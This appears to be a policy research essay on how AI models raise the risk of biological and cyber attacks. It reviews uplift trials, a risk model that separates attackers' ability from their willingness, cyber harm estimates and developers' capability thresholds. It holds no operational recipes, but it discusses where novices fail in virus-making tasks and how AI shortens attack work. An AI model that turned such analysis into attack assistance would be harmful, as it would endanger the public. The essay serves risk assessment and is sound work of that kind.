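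These uplift trials measure ability and the chance of success, but not willingness, because everyone in a trial has agreed to attempt the task. A trial could show the same uplift in World A, where one able person in 10,000 would attack, as in World B, where one in 10 million would.

### Plans on paper

Most trials stop at a written plan because researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack. In April 2026, Anthropic described one such trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defense had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a hard-to-make virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

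| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet and did significantly worse than those with Mythos Preview. But nobody wrote a complete procedure, and a procedure fails whether it has four fatal mistakes or seven.

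At most two people made fewer than four mistakes, so the scores were more bunched than they would be if mistakes were random. Almost everyone probably failed at the same few steps. The chance of a working procedure could therefore stay near zero until a model solves those steps, and then rise quickly. If mistakes were random, a modest drop in the average, from 6.6 to 4.3, would mean ten times as many working procedures, or about one in 74 instead of one in 735.

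Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested people with much less training. Their trial at Amazon had 527 non-experts, about 140 of whom planned a biological attack as their task. This group had taken at least one college biology course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some used an unreleased AI model and others used a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used.

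The researchers counted uplift only if the AI clearly improved both new plans and existing ones, by at least a tenth of the rating scale. The AI did not meet this standard in biology, although experts rated its instructions at least as good as an expert's in 19% of cases. The standard is strict, because a model that helped beginners write new plans but not improve existing ones would fail it. For radiological weapons, the AI met the standard, and Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model more widely.

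Earlier trials used models that are now well out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial of May 2025, in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as the group with only the internet, according to a table in Gupta and colleagues. This ratio compares scores, not how many people could succeed. If the average score rose from 20 points to 50, but a plan needed 95 points to work, both groups might have produced no workable plans.

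RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model from the summer of 2023. It found no clear difference in how workable the plans were (P = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). With only 15 teams, the exercise could have missed a fairly large effect.

### Skill or time

Two later exercises at Anthropic show how hard it can be to tell whether people are held back by a lack of skill or by the effort a task takes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that six biologists, each working with an AI specialist and Claude Mythos 5, had spent 16 hours designing a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all three teams that had one.

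Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average is 580 hours. Two people using AI worked 16 hours each, or 32 hours in total. If the graders were right, the AI made the work about 18 times as fast.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the other biologists' work. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

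The graders in June were describing how much effort the work takes, while most of the participants in September seem to have been saying that it required skills they lacked. The participants may only have meant that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours. Neither exercise had a comparison group without AI, so we have no measurement to settle this.

Expertise still helped people use the models. Testers who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others included those errors in their plans. A beginner may think a plan is good when an expert can see what is wrong with it.

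### Work in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Nobody taught them the methods. All of them had the internet, and one of the two groups also had the leading AI models, with their safety filters turned off.

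| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with four people succeeding compared with five in the other group. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three-quarters of the time. The ratio between the groups is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

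The difference in percentage points is less uncertain. By a standard calculation, the AI could have had any effect on the completion rate from lowering it by about 10 points to raising it by about 7. Righetti, who also worked on the trial, sets the threshold for concern at an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. An increase that large looks unlikely for the 2025 models, at least within eight weeks.

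But an increase of one percentage point could matter if millions of people had access. Researchers would need about 20,000 volunteers to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At the same cost per volunteer, the larger trial would cost about $250 million.

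AI users did make more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more AI users than other participants reached the step, and AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Across all tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants without AI show what novices could already do. Five of the 76 completed the core tasks with no teacher, and more than half grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. At least for this step, unwritten skill was less of a barrier than experts believed. This suggests that more people could learn to do such work than a count of trained biologists would indicate, which gives some support to the view that rare harms are rare because few people try. However, the organizers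 supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process.

### Bad advice and unpracticed hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. They studied one task in which people had to choose materials and a method at a computer before doing the laboratory work. They found an explanation for the poor laboratory results besides the possibility that a chatbot can't teach manual skill.

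In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials succeeded (21%), which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination that could work, so the success rate at the laboratory stage could have been as high as 41%.

The AI models had often given them wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. However, better advice would not help the 17 people who had a workable combination and still failed.

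AI helped much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and solved longer problems, some with up to 13 hours to work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

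The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. The novices evidently made the results worse, as the biologists with Mythos Preview may also have done. A person may soon need little skill to answer questions on a screen if they accept the model's answers, but someone still has to do the work in a laboratory.

### Trials in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, an AI agent can sometimes both give advice and do the work. For example, Anthropic engineers asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. This was not a controlled trial, because no similar group tried without AI.

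*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a controlled study of penetration testing, in which people with permission attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 paid participants by experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. They also ran the agent by itself against the same target with the same testing budget, and it did not get into any of the internal computers.

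An attacker relying on that agent would therefore have needed to contribute something. But the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was not among the strongest models available, so the result is a poor guide to what the best systems can do alone. To test for a skill barrier, researchers would also need to compare beginners using a strong model with experts using none. If the beginners did as well as the experts, AI would have removed the barrier for that task.

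### How volunteers differ from attackers

Unlike an attacker, volunteers in a trial are paid, face no legal risk, work in a laboratory that someone else has set up, and can order materials without worrying about who will see the order. That worry kept Aum Shinrikyo away from legitimate suppliers, and a trial in a well-equipped laboratory leaves it out.

Trial participants also have some disadvantages compared with real attackers. The volunteers in the laboratory trial could not study at home, email anyone or post a question on a forum, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A determined attacker could do all of these things and keep working for years. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for right answers, which discouraged cheating but also gave them little reason to try very hard. We don't know whether, on balance, trials overstate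 or understate what attackers can do.

Volunteers don't choose the goal either. In Amazon's trial, each participant received a target, a weapon, a budget and about a page on the life and motives of an imaginary attacker. A real attacker would have to want to kill people, choose a biological weapon over a bomb, and stay committed through months of failed work. Most people would drop out at the first of these stages, and a trial starts with all three already settled.

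Volunteers may also be unusually organized. Anyone who can commit to 39 laboratory sessions is probably more reliable than the disturbed loners Amodei worries about. If such loners are worse at following instructions, a trial with students would overstate how much AI could help them.

Forecasters seem to make some allowance for these differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

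### People who give up

Volunteers and attackers may differ most in how long they persist. In the laboratory trial, participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. If half of would-be attackers give up each time the duration doubles, as Righetti estimates, only about 8% of those who would work for a month would continue for a year.

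Help that shortens the work could therefore matter more than help that improves the final result. Suppose 1,000 people would each work for a month on an attack that takes a year, and 10% of those who finish succeed.

| Effect of the AI system | People who finish | People who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 |
| Doubles the success rate | 80 | 16 |
| Cuts the work to three months | 320 | 32 |
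| Cuts the work to one month | 1,000 | 100 |

Doubling the success rate would look like a large effect in a trial where nearly everyone stays to the end. Cutting the work from a year to three months might have no measurable effect in an eight-week trial, because nobody in either group would have finished. Yet in this example, cutting the work to three months produces twice as many successful attacks as doubling the success rate.

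At the top of Righetti's range, 30% would continue for a year. Even then, cutting the work to a month would raise the number of successes from 30 to 100, while doubling the success rate would raise it only to 60.

These savings apply only if AI shortens the whole project. Suppose an attack needs 72 working days of planning and 180 days in a laboratory. If AI cuts the planning to two days, the total falls from 252 days to 182. At the rate of quitting that Righetti estimates, roughly 40% more people would finish. Planning becomes 36 times faster, but the effect is fairly small because the laboratory work takes as long as before.

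### How to measure effort as well as skill

A longer trial could separate the two kinds of difficulty. Suppose 40% of people with AI finish a task within eight weeks, compared with 10% of people without it. The researchers could give both groups another four months. If the group without AI catches up, the AI mainly saved time. If that group stays at around 10%, the AI probably supplied a skill that people couldn't easily learn by themselves. The trial should also include experts, since AI might save an expert months of work without changing whether the expert eventually succeeds.

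To measure how effort affects persistence, researchers would have to let people quit. They could offer a prize for success instead of hourly pay, and offer ordinary paid work each day as an alternative. If they varied the size of the prize at random, they could see how much money it takes to keep people going, and how much less it takes when they have AI. The task could be harmless, provided it was about as long, tedious and prone to failure as the dangerous work.

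Such a trial would be expensive, and companies can release several new models before it ends. Anthropic already says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. But persistence probably changes more slowly than AI does, so researchers could measure it once and combine the result with shorter tests of how much time each new model saves.

The results would apply best to people who attack for money. Someone who gives up on a harmless task after a month might keep going for years if they believed in a cause, and no prize would reproduce that motive.

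## Risk models that estimate ability and willingness separately

A trial can show how many more people could do dangerous work with AI help. To estimate the risk, someone also has to estimate how many of them would want to. Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, has done this for attacks in which one to five people deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model excludes governments, larger terrorist groups, and weapons such as anthrax that don't spread from person to person.

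The model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups worldwide: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else.

### From people to attacks

Righetti counts only people who could afford the $10,000 to $100,000 needed to equip a small laboratory. He starts with the about 3,000 relevant biology doctorates that American universities award each year. He then adds earlier graduates, discounting their number because some of their skills are out of date, and scales the result up to the world. The number of people is one of the better-known factors, yet his estimate for biologists still ranges from 40,000 to 400,000.

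Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, given how long they would keep trying. An earlier panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success. A larger survey implied only about 11% for biologists, partly because it accounts for people who give up. Righetti chose 20% for this share.

Operational success is the chance that someone who could do the laboratory work could also get the materials, avoid the police and release the virus. To estimate it, Righetti looked at other crimes. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, but those thieves had more resources than most lone attackers. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, but presidents are unusually well guarded. He settled on 65% for biologists, who can more easily explain what they are doing, and 26%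 for the others. His summary table labels these figures as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the detailed tables show that they are success rates.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Able people | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
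| Willing each year, per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks a year | 0.0066 | 0.0030 | 0.0005 |

The three groups together would carry out 0.0101 attacks a year, or about one a century. This total excludes people who would try and fail, because the model counts people as able only if they would succeed.

Biologists make up 13% of the people able to attack but account for two-thirds of the attacks, entirely because Righetti assumes they are much more willing than the other two groups.

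Righetti reports about twice as many able people in the two less-trained groups as the table's percentages imply. The table lists these groups' operational success as 26%, but his text gives 50%, which would explain nearly all of the gap. He doesn't say why the two figures differ.

Righetti estimates that an attack would have about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He rounds up from 16%, the product of a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick the right design, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. With a 1% yearly chance of an attack, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.2% a year.

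Righetti also ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing every factor at random from its plausible range. The central result was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

Righetti bases the number of deaths on natural epidemics, with an average of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The simulation gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. The 2,000 figure seems to be the median, and the average would be higher because a few runs have enormous death tolls. If the results follow the skewed curve he uses for many of his inputs, the average is about 9,000. An insurer would care about the average because the rare disasters would bankrupt it.

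### What AI help would change

Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.

Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates. Righetti assumes that it also doubles to 40% for biologists and reaches 1% for everyone else. He leaves operational success unchanged. The newly able people would probably be less competent than those who could have succeeded without help, but he expects the AI's planning advice to roughly make up for that. He also doubles willingness in the two less-trained groups, reasoning that more people will try something if they expect it to work.

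The next table multiplies his central percentages, with and without that last assumption.

| | Able people | Attacks a year if willingness stays the same | Attacks a year if it doubles in the less-trained groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 39,000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Science graduates | 572,000 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Everyone else | 520,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1,131,000 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
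| Yearly chance of an epidemic | | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Righetti's simulation gives similar totals, with 981,000 able people and a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic. The method used for the table puts the chance without AI help at 0.15%, so the full scenario raises it by about one percentage point. If willingness stays the same, the rise is only about half a point. A little under half of the added risk therefore depends on the assumption that easier attacks attract more attempts.

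Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at roughly $100 billion. Without the increase in willingness, the same method would give about $57 billion.

Doubling willingness matters this much only because AI help makes so many more people able. Without AI help, doubling it in the same two groups would raise the chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.19%. Righetti found the same kind of interaction when he varied the figures for science graduates alone. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only their laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to 1 in a million. When he raised both, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

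He may have been inconsistent in leaving the biologists' willingness unchanged. Their chance of success in the laboratory doubles too, so by his own reasoning more of them should try. If their willingness also doubled, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 1.4%.

In the scenario, biologists' share of attacks also falls from two-thirds at present to about a fifth. Most of the risk would then come from people whose willingness to attack nobody has been able to observe.

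In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI or other tools also help attackers find a more dangerous virus, while the number of able people and their willingness stay the same. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths nearly quadruple, from 14,000 to 52,000, because each epidemic would be worse.

### Estimating how many people would try

Righetti used four kinds of evidence to estimate willingness, which he defines as spending at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus for an attack.

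| Evidence | Willing each year, per million people |
|---|---|
| Past plots with biological agents | about 0.01 |
| Plots to kill American presidents | about 0.1 |
| Extreme beliefs | more than 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey answers about science graduates | less than 0.01 to 100 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of five million. With 100,000 able science graduates, the lowest implies one attack every 500,000 years and the highest implies ten a year. Righetti treats both as limits and doesn't think either is likely.

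For past plots, he started from 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people had sought biological agents. About half of those people seemed to have a science degree. He estimated that about two of them would have chosen a contagious disease if they had been able to make one, though no record can settle this.

The comparison with assassinations assumes that people around the world would attempt to cause an epidemic about as often as Americans are publicly known to have plotted to kill their president. Righetti also looked at mass shootings, serial killings and suicides by pilots. He thinks epidemic attacks are probably more than ten times rarer than any of these crimes, but he also thinks public records miss many attempts.

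The estimated rate depends as much on the choice of population as on the number of plots. Righetti divides the 32 assassination plots by 400 million person-years, but the whole American population lives through that many in little more than a year. He must be counting a much smaller group, perhaps people with scientific training. If the plotters could have come from the general public, the rate per person would be far lower.

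For extreme beliefs, he estimated how many people hold views that might justify causing an epidemic, then multiplied that number by the share of people with other extreme beliefs who act on them violently. He considered only three ideologies, so he treats the result as a minimum.

The survey answers varied the most. Some were so high that Righetti suspects respondents misread the question, and he gave the survey less weight than the historical comparisons. But both the experts and the general forecasters surveyed thought biologists were far more likely than other people to try.

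His final estimate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is about three times the figure from past plots and a third of the figure from assassinations. He gives both this estimate and the one for biologists a tenfold range in either direction.

That uncertainty raises the expected risk. If rates of 0.03, 0.3 and 3 per million were equally likely for biologists, the average would be 1.1 per million, nearly four times the central estimate. Someone who planned around only the central estimate would therefore underestimate the expected number of attacks, even if the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

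Righetti expects willingness to be harder to estimate than the other factors, though he thinks government agencies with private information may be able to do better.

### What other forecasters expect

In March and April 2025, Righetti paid eleven reviewers to spend about five hours checking the model and giving their own value for every factor. Six were experts on the subject and five were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

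Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. The experts expected AI to increase the number of people with the ability from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller rise than Righetti's. The superforecasters' estimate of science graduates' willingness was about three times his. Individual reviewers disagreed more than these medians indicate, and in several cases one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely outside another's.

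The reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. They later saw one another's answers and could revise their own.

A larger survey collected forecasts from people who hadn't seen the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

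Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecast means the median expert should now put the risk at 1.5%.

Later answers don't support such a large increase. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters a similar question around the time of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help novices. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters may reasonably have given more weight to what people did in a laboratory than to how well a model answers questions.

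The forecasters also said how they would update their forecasts after various possible results from a repeat of the trial. Their answers are close to what Righetti's baseline implies if AI gives more amateurs the ability but doesn't change biologists' ability or anyone's willingness.

| Increase in the number of able amateurs | Increase in risk in the forecasts | Increase in risk in the model |
|---|---|---|
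| 5 times | 2.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 4.1 times |

In the model, the risk rises more slowly than amateur ability because most of the initial risk comes from biologists. The forecasters may have reasoned similarly, but the close match could also be a coincidence. Their forecasts include accidents at legitimate laboratories, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to attack. We can't tell from a single number for all human-caused outbreaks whether a forecaster expects more accidents, more able attackers or more willing ones.

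The experts in the larger survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if AI companies made their models harder to trick and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Both measures would make an attempt more likely to fail without making anyone less hostile.

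### A model of cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the same kind of multiplication to cyberattacks, where there are many more cases to learn from. They sort attackers into five tiers, with low-skilled criminals who send huge numbers of messages at the bottom and governments that attack strategic targets at the top. They calculate that the expected harm from ten types of attack across these tiers totals $500 billion a year without AI.

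They then estimate how many more attempts people would make if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and how often those additional attempts would succeed.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year now | Share that succeed now | Attempts AI would add | Share of those that would succeed | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 80 million | 10% | 16 million | 12% | $19.2 billion |
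| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 60% | $12 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on well-defended organizations | 2,500 | 20% | 125 | 1% | $0.06 billion |

AI attracts less skilled newcomers to the most skilled types of attack, and Anterola and colleagues assume that most of these newcomers fail. About one of the 125 additional zero-day attacks would succeed, compared with 500 successes by existing attackers. If the newcomers succeeded at the same rate as existing attackers, 25 of their attacks would succeed and cause $1.25 billion in harm.

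The ten types together add $67.9 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from the two least skilled tiers. This fits the idea that AI does most of its damage where skill was never the main barrier, but it is not independent evidence for it, because Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts and the success rates and adjusted them to make the baseline total $500 billion.

Even the better-measured inputs are uncertain. The 60% success rate for ransomware comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate for this tier at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack. They acknowledge the sevenfold difference and leave it unresolved.

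The total also leaves out a large effect that the paper's general equation would include. It assumes that AI raises the success rate only for the added attempts, while existing attackers do no better than before. If existing attackers in the three lower tiers succeeded as often as the added attempts, they would cause about $97 billion in further harm, more than the whole reported increase. In fraud, AI has mostly reached people who were already committing it, which is a reason to take this effect seriously. However, the calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders, so the true increase could be smaller.

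Anterola and colleagues warn that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt 50 ransomware attacks a year. If AI agents let each of them attempt 5,000, the total rises from 50,000 to 5 million, even though nobody new has become able or willing to attack. Knowing how many attacks one willing person can run would then be more useful than knowing what share of people are willing. The cost of computing and the strength of defenses would limit the number of attacks.

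This is less likely in biology as long as someone has to do the laboratory work by hand. It could change if attackers gained access to automated laboratories.

### How much depends on willingness

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for the risk of biological attacks because there is too little data to check it against. In cybersecurity, they point out, researchers can compare a bad estimate with what happens and correct it. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for this, however carefully experts make their estimates. Righetti accepts much of their argument but thinks governments and companies will have to make decisions anyway, and that an explicit estimate at least lets others see and dispute the assumptions.

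The yearly percentage from such a model is weak evidence about the level of danger. If everyone were ten times less willing than Righetti assumes, the chance of an epidemic with AI help would be about 0.11% a year, which is lower than his estimate without AI help. If everyone were ten times more willing, it would be about 11%. Uncertainty about willingness can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold, while the AI system in his scenario changes it about sevenfold.

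The relative increase is more reliable, because an error that affects every group equally cancels out. It still depends on how willing the groups are relative to one another. If only biologists would attack, the added ability in Righetti's scenario would double the risk, since twice as many of them could succeed. If all three groups were equally willing, the risk would rise about twelvefold.

Amodei worries that AI will give biologists' abilities to people without their temperament. By the same numbers, even if these newly able amateurs were only as willing to attack as Righetti thinks biologists are, there would be an attack about every three years and a nearly 7% chance of an epidemic each year. The risk would be this high because there would be so many more of them than there are biologists.

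Researchers could better judge which of these cases is closest to the truth if they knew whether people without scientific training are as likely as biologists to attempt mass killing when they believe they can succeed. A better count of able people would help less and would not settle the question. Researchers could look for evidence in attacks that need little skill, which both groups can already carry out, though an amateur who would use a gun might still have no interest in using a virus.

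## How capability thresholds could take willingness into account

AI developers define capability thresholds by what a model could help someone do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, but none specifies how many people a model would have to help or how likely those people would be to attack.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19. This means the model would let a well-funded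 team do what a team with only the best AI models of 2023 could do only by recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Because the 2023 baseline is fixed, Anthropic can't keep a new model below the threshold by comparing it with last month's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic sets none. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic once listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk without setting a threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026.

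| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | "Significantly help" | Potential catastrophe |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Replaces a leading specialist | As bad as Covid-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices | Enables them to create a threat | A biological or chemical threat |
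| OpenAI, cyber, High | Anyone | Automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | No level given |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Anyone | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | No level given |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Anyone | "Sufficient uplift" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

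The biology thresholds mostly concern skill that the attacker lacks. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is more about labor, since a model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Such a model could help even an expert gang a great deal by doing work its members already know how to do.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is the only one in the table based on expected harm, which depends on how many people attack. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. But the wording of Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't include an estimate of the number of attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind handles misuse in general. Its researchers consider what kinds of attackers there might be and how much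 damage they would do, then choose a level of capability and match it to a test score. The researchers' beliefs about attackers can affect where they set the threshold, but an outsider who sees only the threshold can't check those beliefs.

Anthropic also makes assumptions about willingness. Once a model reaches the first weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer argue that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. That likelihood depends on what users want as well as what they can do. In 2025, Anthropic said it didn't need to protect models at that threshold against theft by sophisticated insiders, partly because few employees could steal one, while the danger came from large numbers of users. That reasoning makes sense only if a very small share of people would misuse the model.

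### Undefined words and legal harm levels

Many important words in these thresholds have no measurable definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" without conditions that anyone could check.

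*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, points out that it is unclear whether a model reaches the High threshold for biology by enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If the novices are the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model, the threshold could mean enabling 2,000 people or all 20 million.

In its trial of plans for obtaining a biological weapon, Anthropic did set a numerical level of concern, at 2.8 times the score of people without AI. Claude Opus 4 came slightly below it, at 2.53 times. This threshold is more precise than "significantly help", but it is still a ratio of scores rather than a number of people.

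California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the severity of harm more precisely. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws cover risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the damage must come from a single incident, so a ransomware attack costing $1.1 billion would qualify but 100,000 separate frauds costing $2 billion in total would not.

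These levels are far below the 10,000 deaths at which Righetti's model begins. The Rajneeshees' attack in Oregon put about 45 people in the hospital, which would fall just short of 51 serious injuries if only those people count as seriously injured. Many more people could cause 51 injuries than could start an epidemic, and they may also be more willing to do so. A regulator therefore couldn't use Righetti's estimates of ability and willingness for everything the laws cover.

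California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague thresholds make it harder to decide whether a company has violated its policy.

### The argument for looser thresholds

If a new model makes 50,000 more people able to attack, and they are as willing as those who were already able to, attacks would increase by 5% in World B but about fiftyfold in World A. A threshold based on how much the model helps each person would trigger the same safeguards in both worlds, even though they would prevent very little in World B.

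Unnecessary safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. If most capable attackers already have all the software flaws they want to exploit, blocking that work may slow defenders more than attackers.

A company can also tighten its safeguards later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that people will notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, at least for models that a company runs on its own computers and can withdraw. On this view, a developer could start with a fairly loose threshold and use the first small incidents to decide whether to change it.

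### Why the argument may fail

The 5% estimate depends on the newcomers being no more willing than the people who could already attack. If the 50,000 newcomers were 20 times as willing, they would commit as many attacks as World B's original million, and the total would double.

More people may also become willing to attack after a model is released, for example because of a new ideology. A company can then restrict a model it runs itself, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The argument for looser thresholds is therefore much weaker for downloadable models.

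A single biological attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues in its February 2026 risk report that even a modest increase in the chance of such an attack deserves high priority, because defenses are hard to build and there may be no early warning. It gives chemical weapons lower priority partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, which would give others a chance to notice. Waiting for small incidents is therefore reasonable for fraud and much cybercrime, but a poor plan for contagious diseases.

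Some increases in ability matter little, however, even when the possible harm is severe. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates gives about 3,750 expected deaths a year without AI help. A model that raised the chance of an epidemic by a hundredth of its present level would add about 38 deaths a year, while one that doubled it would add 3,750. To estimate the increase, the developer still needs some estimate of willingness.

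### Labor without accomplices

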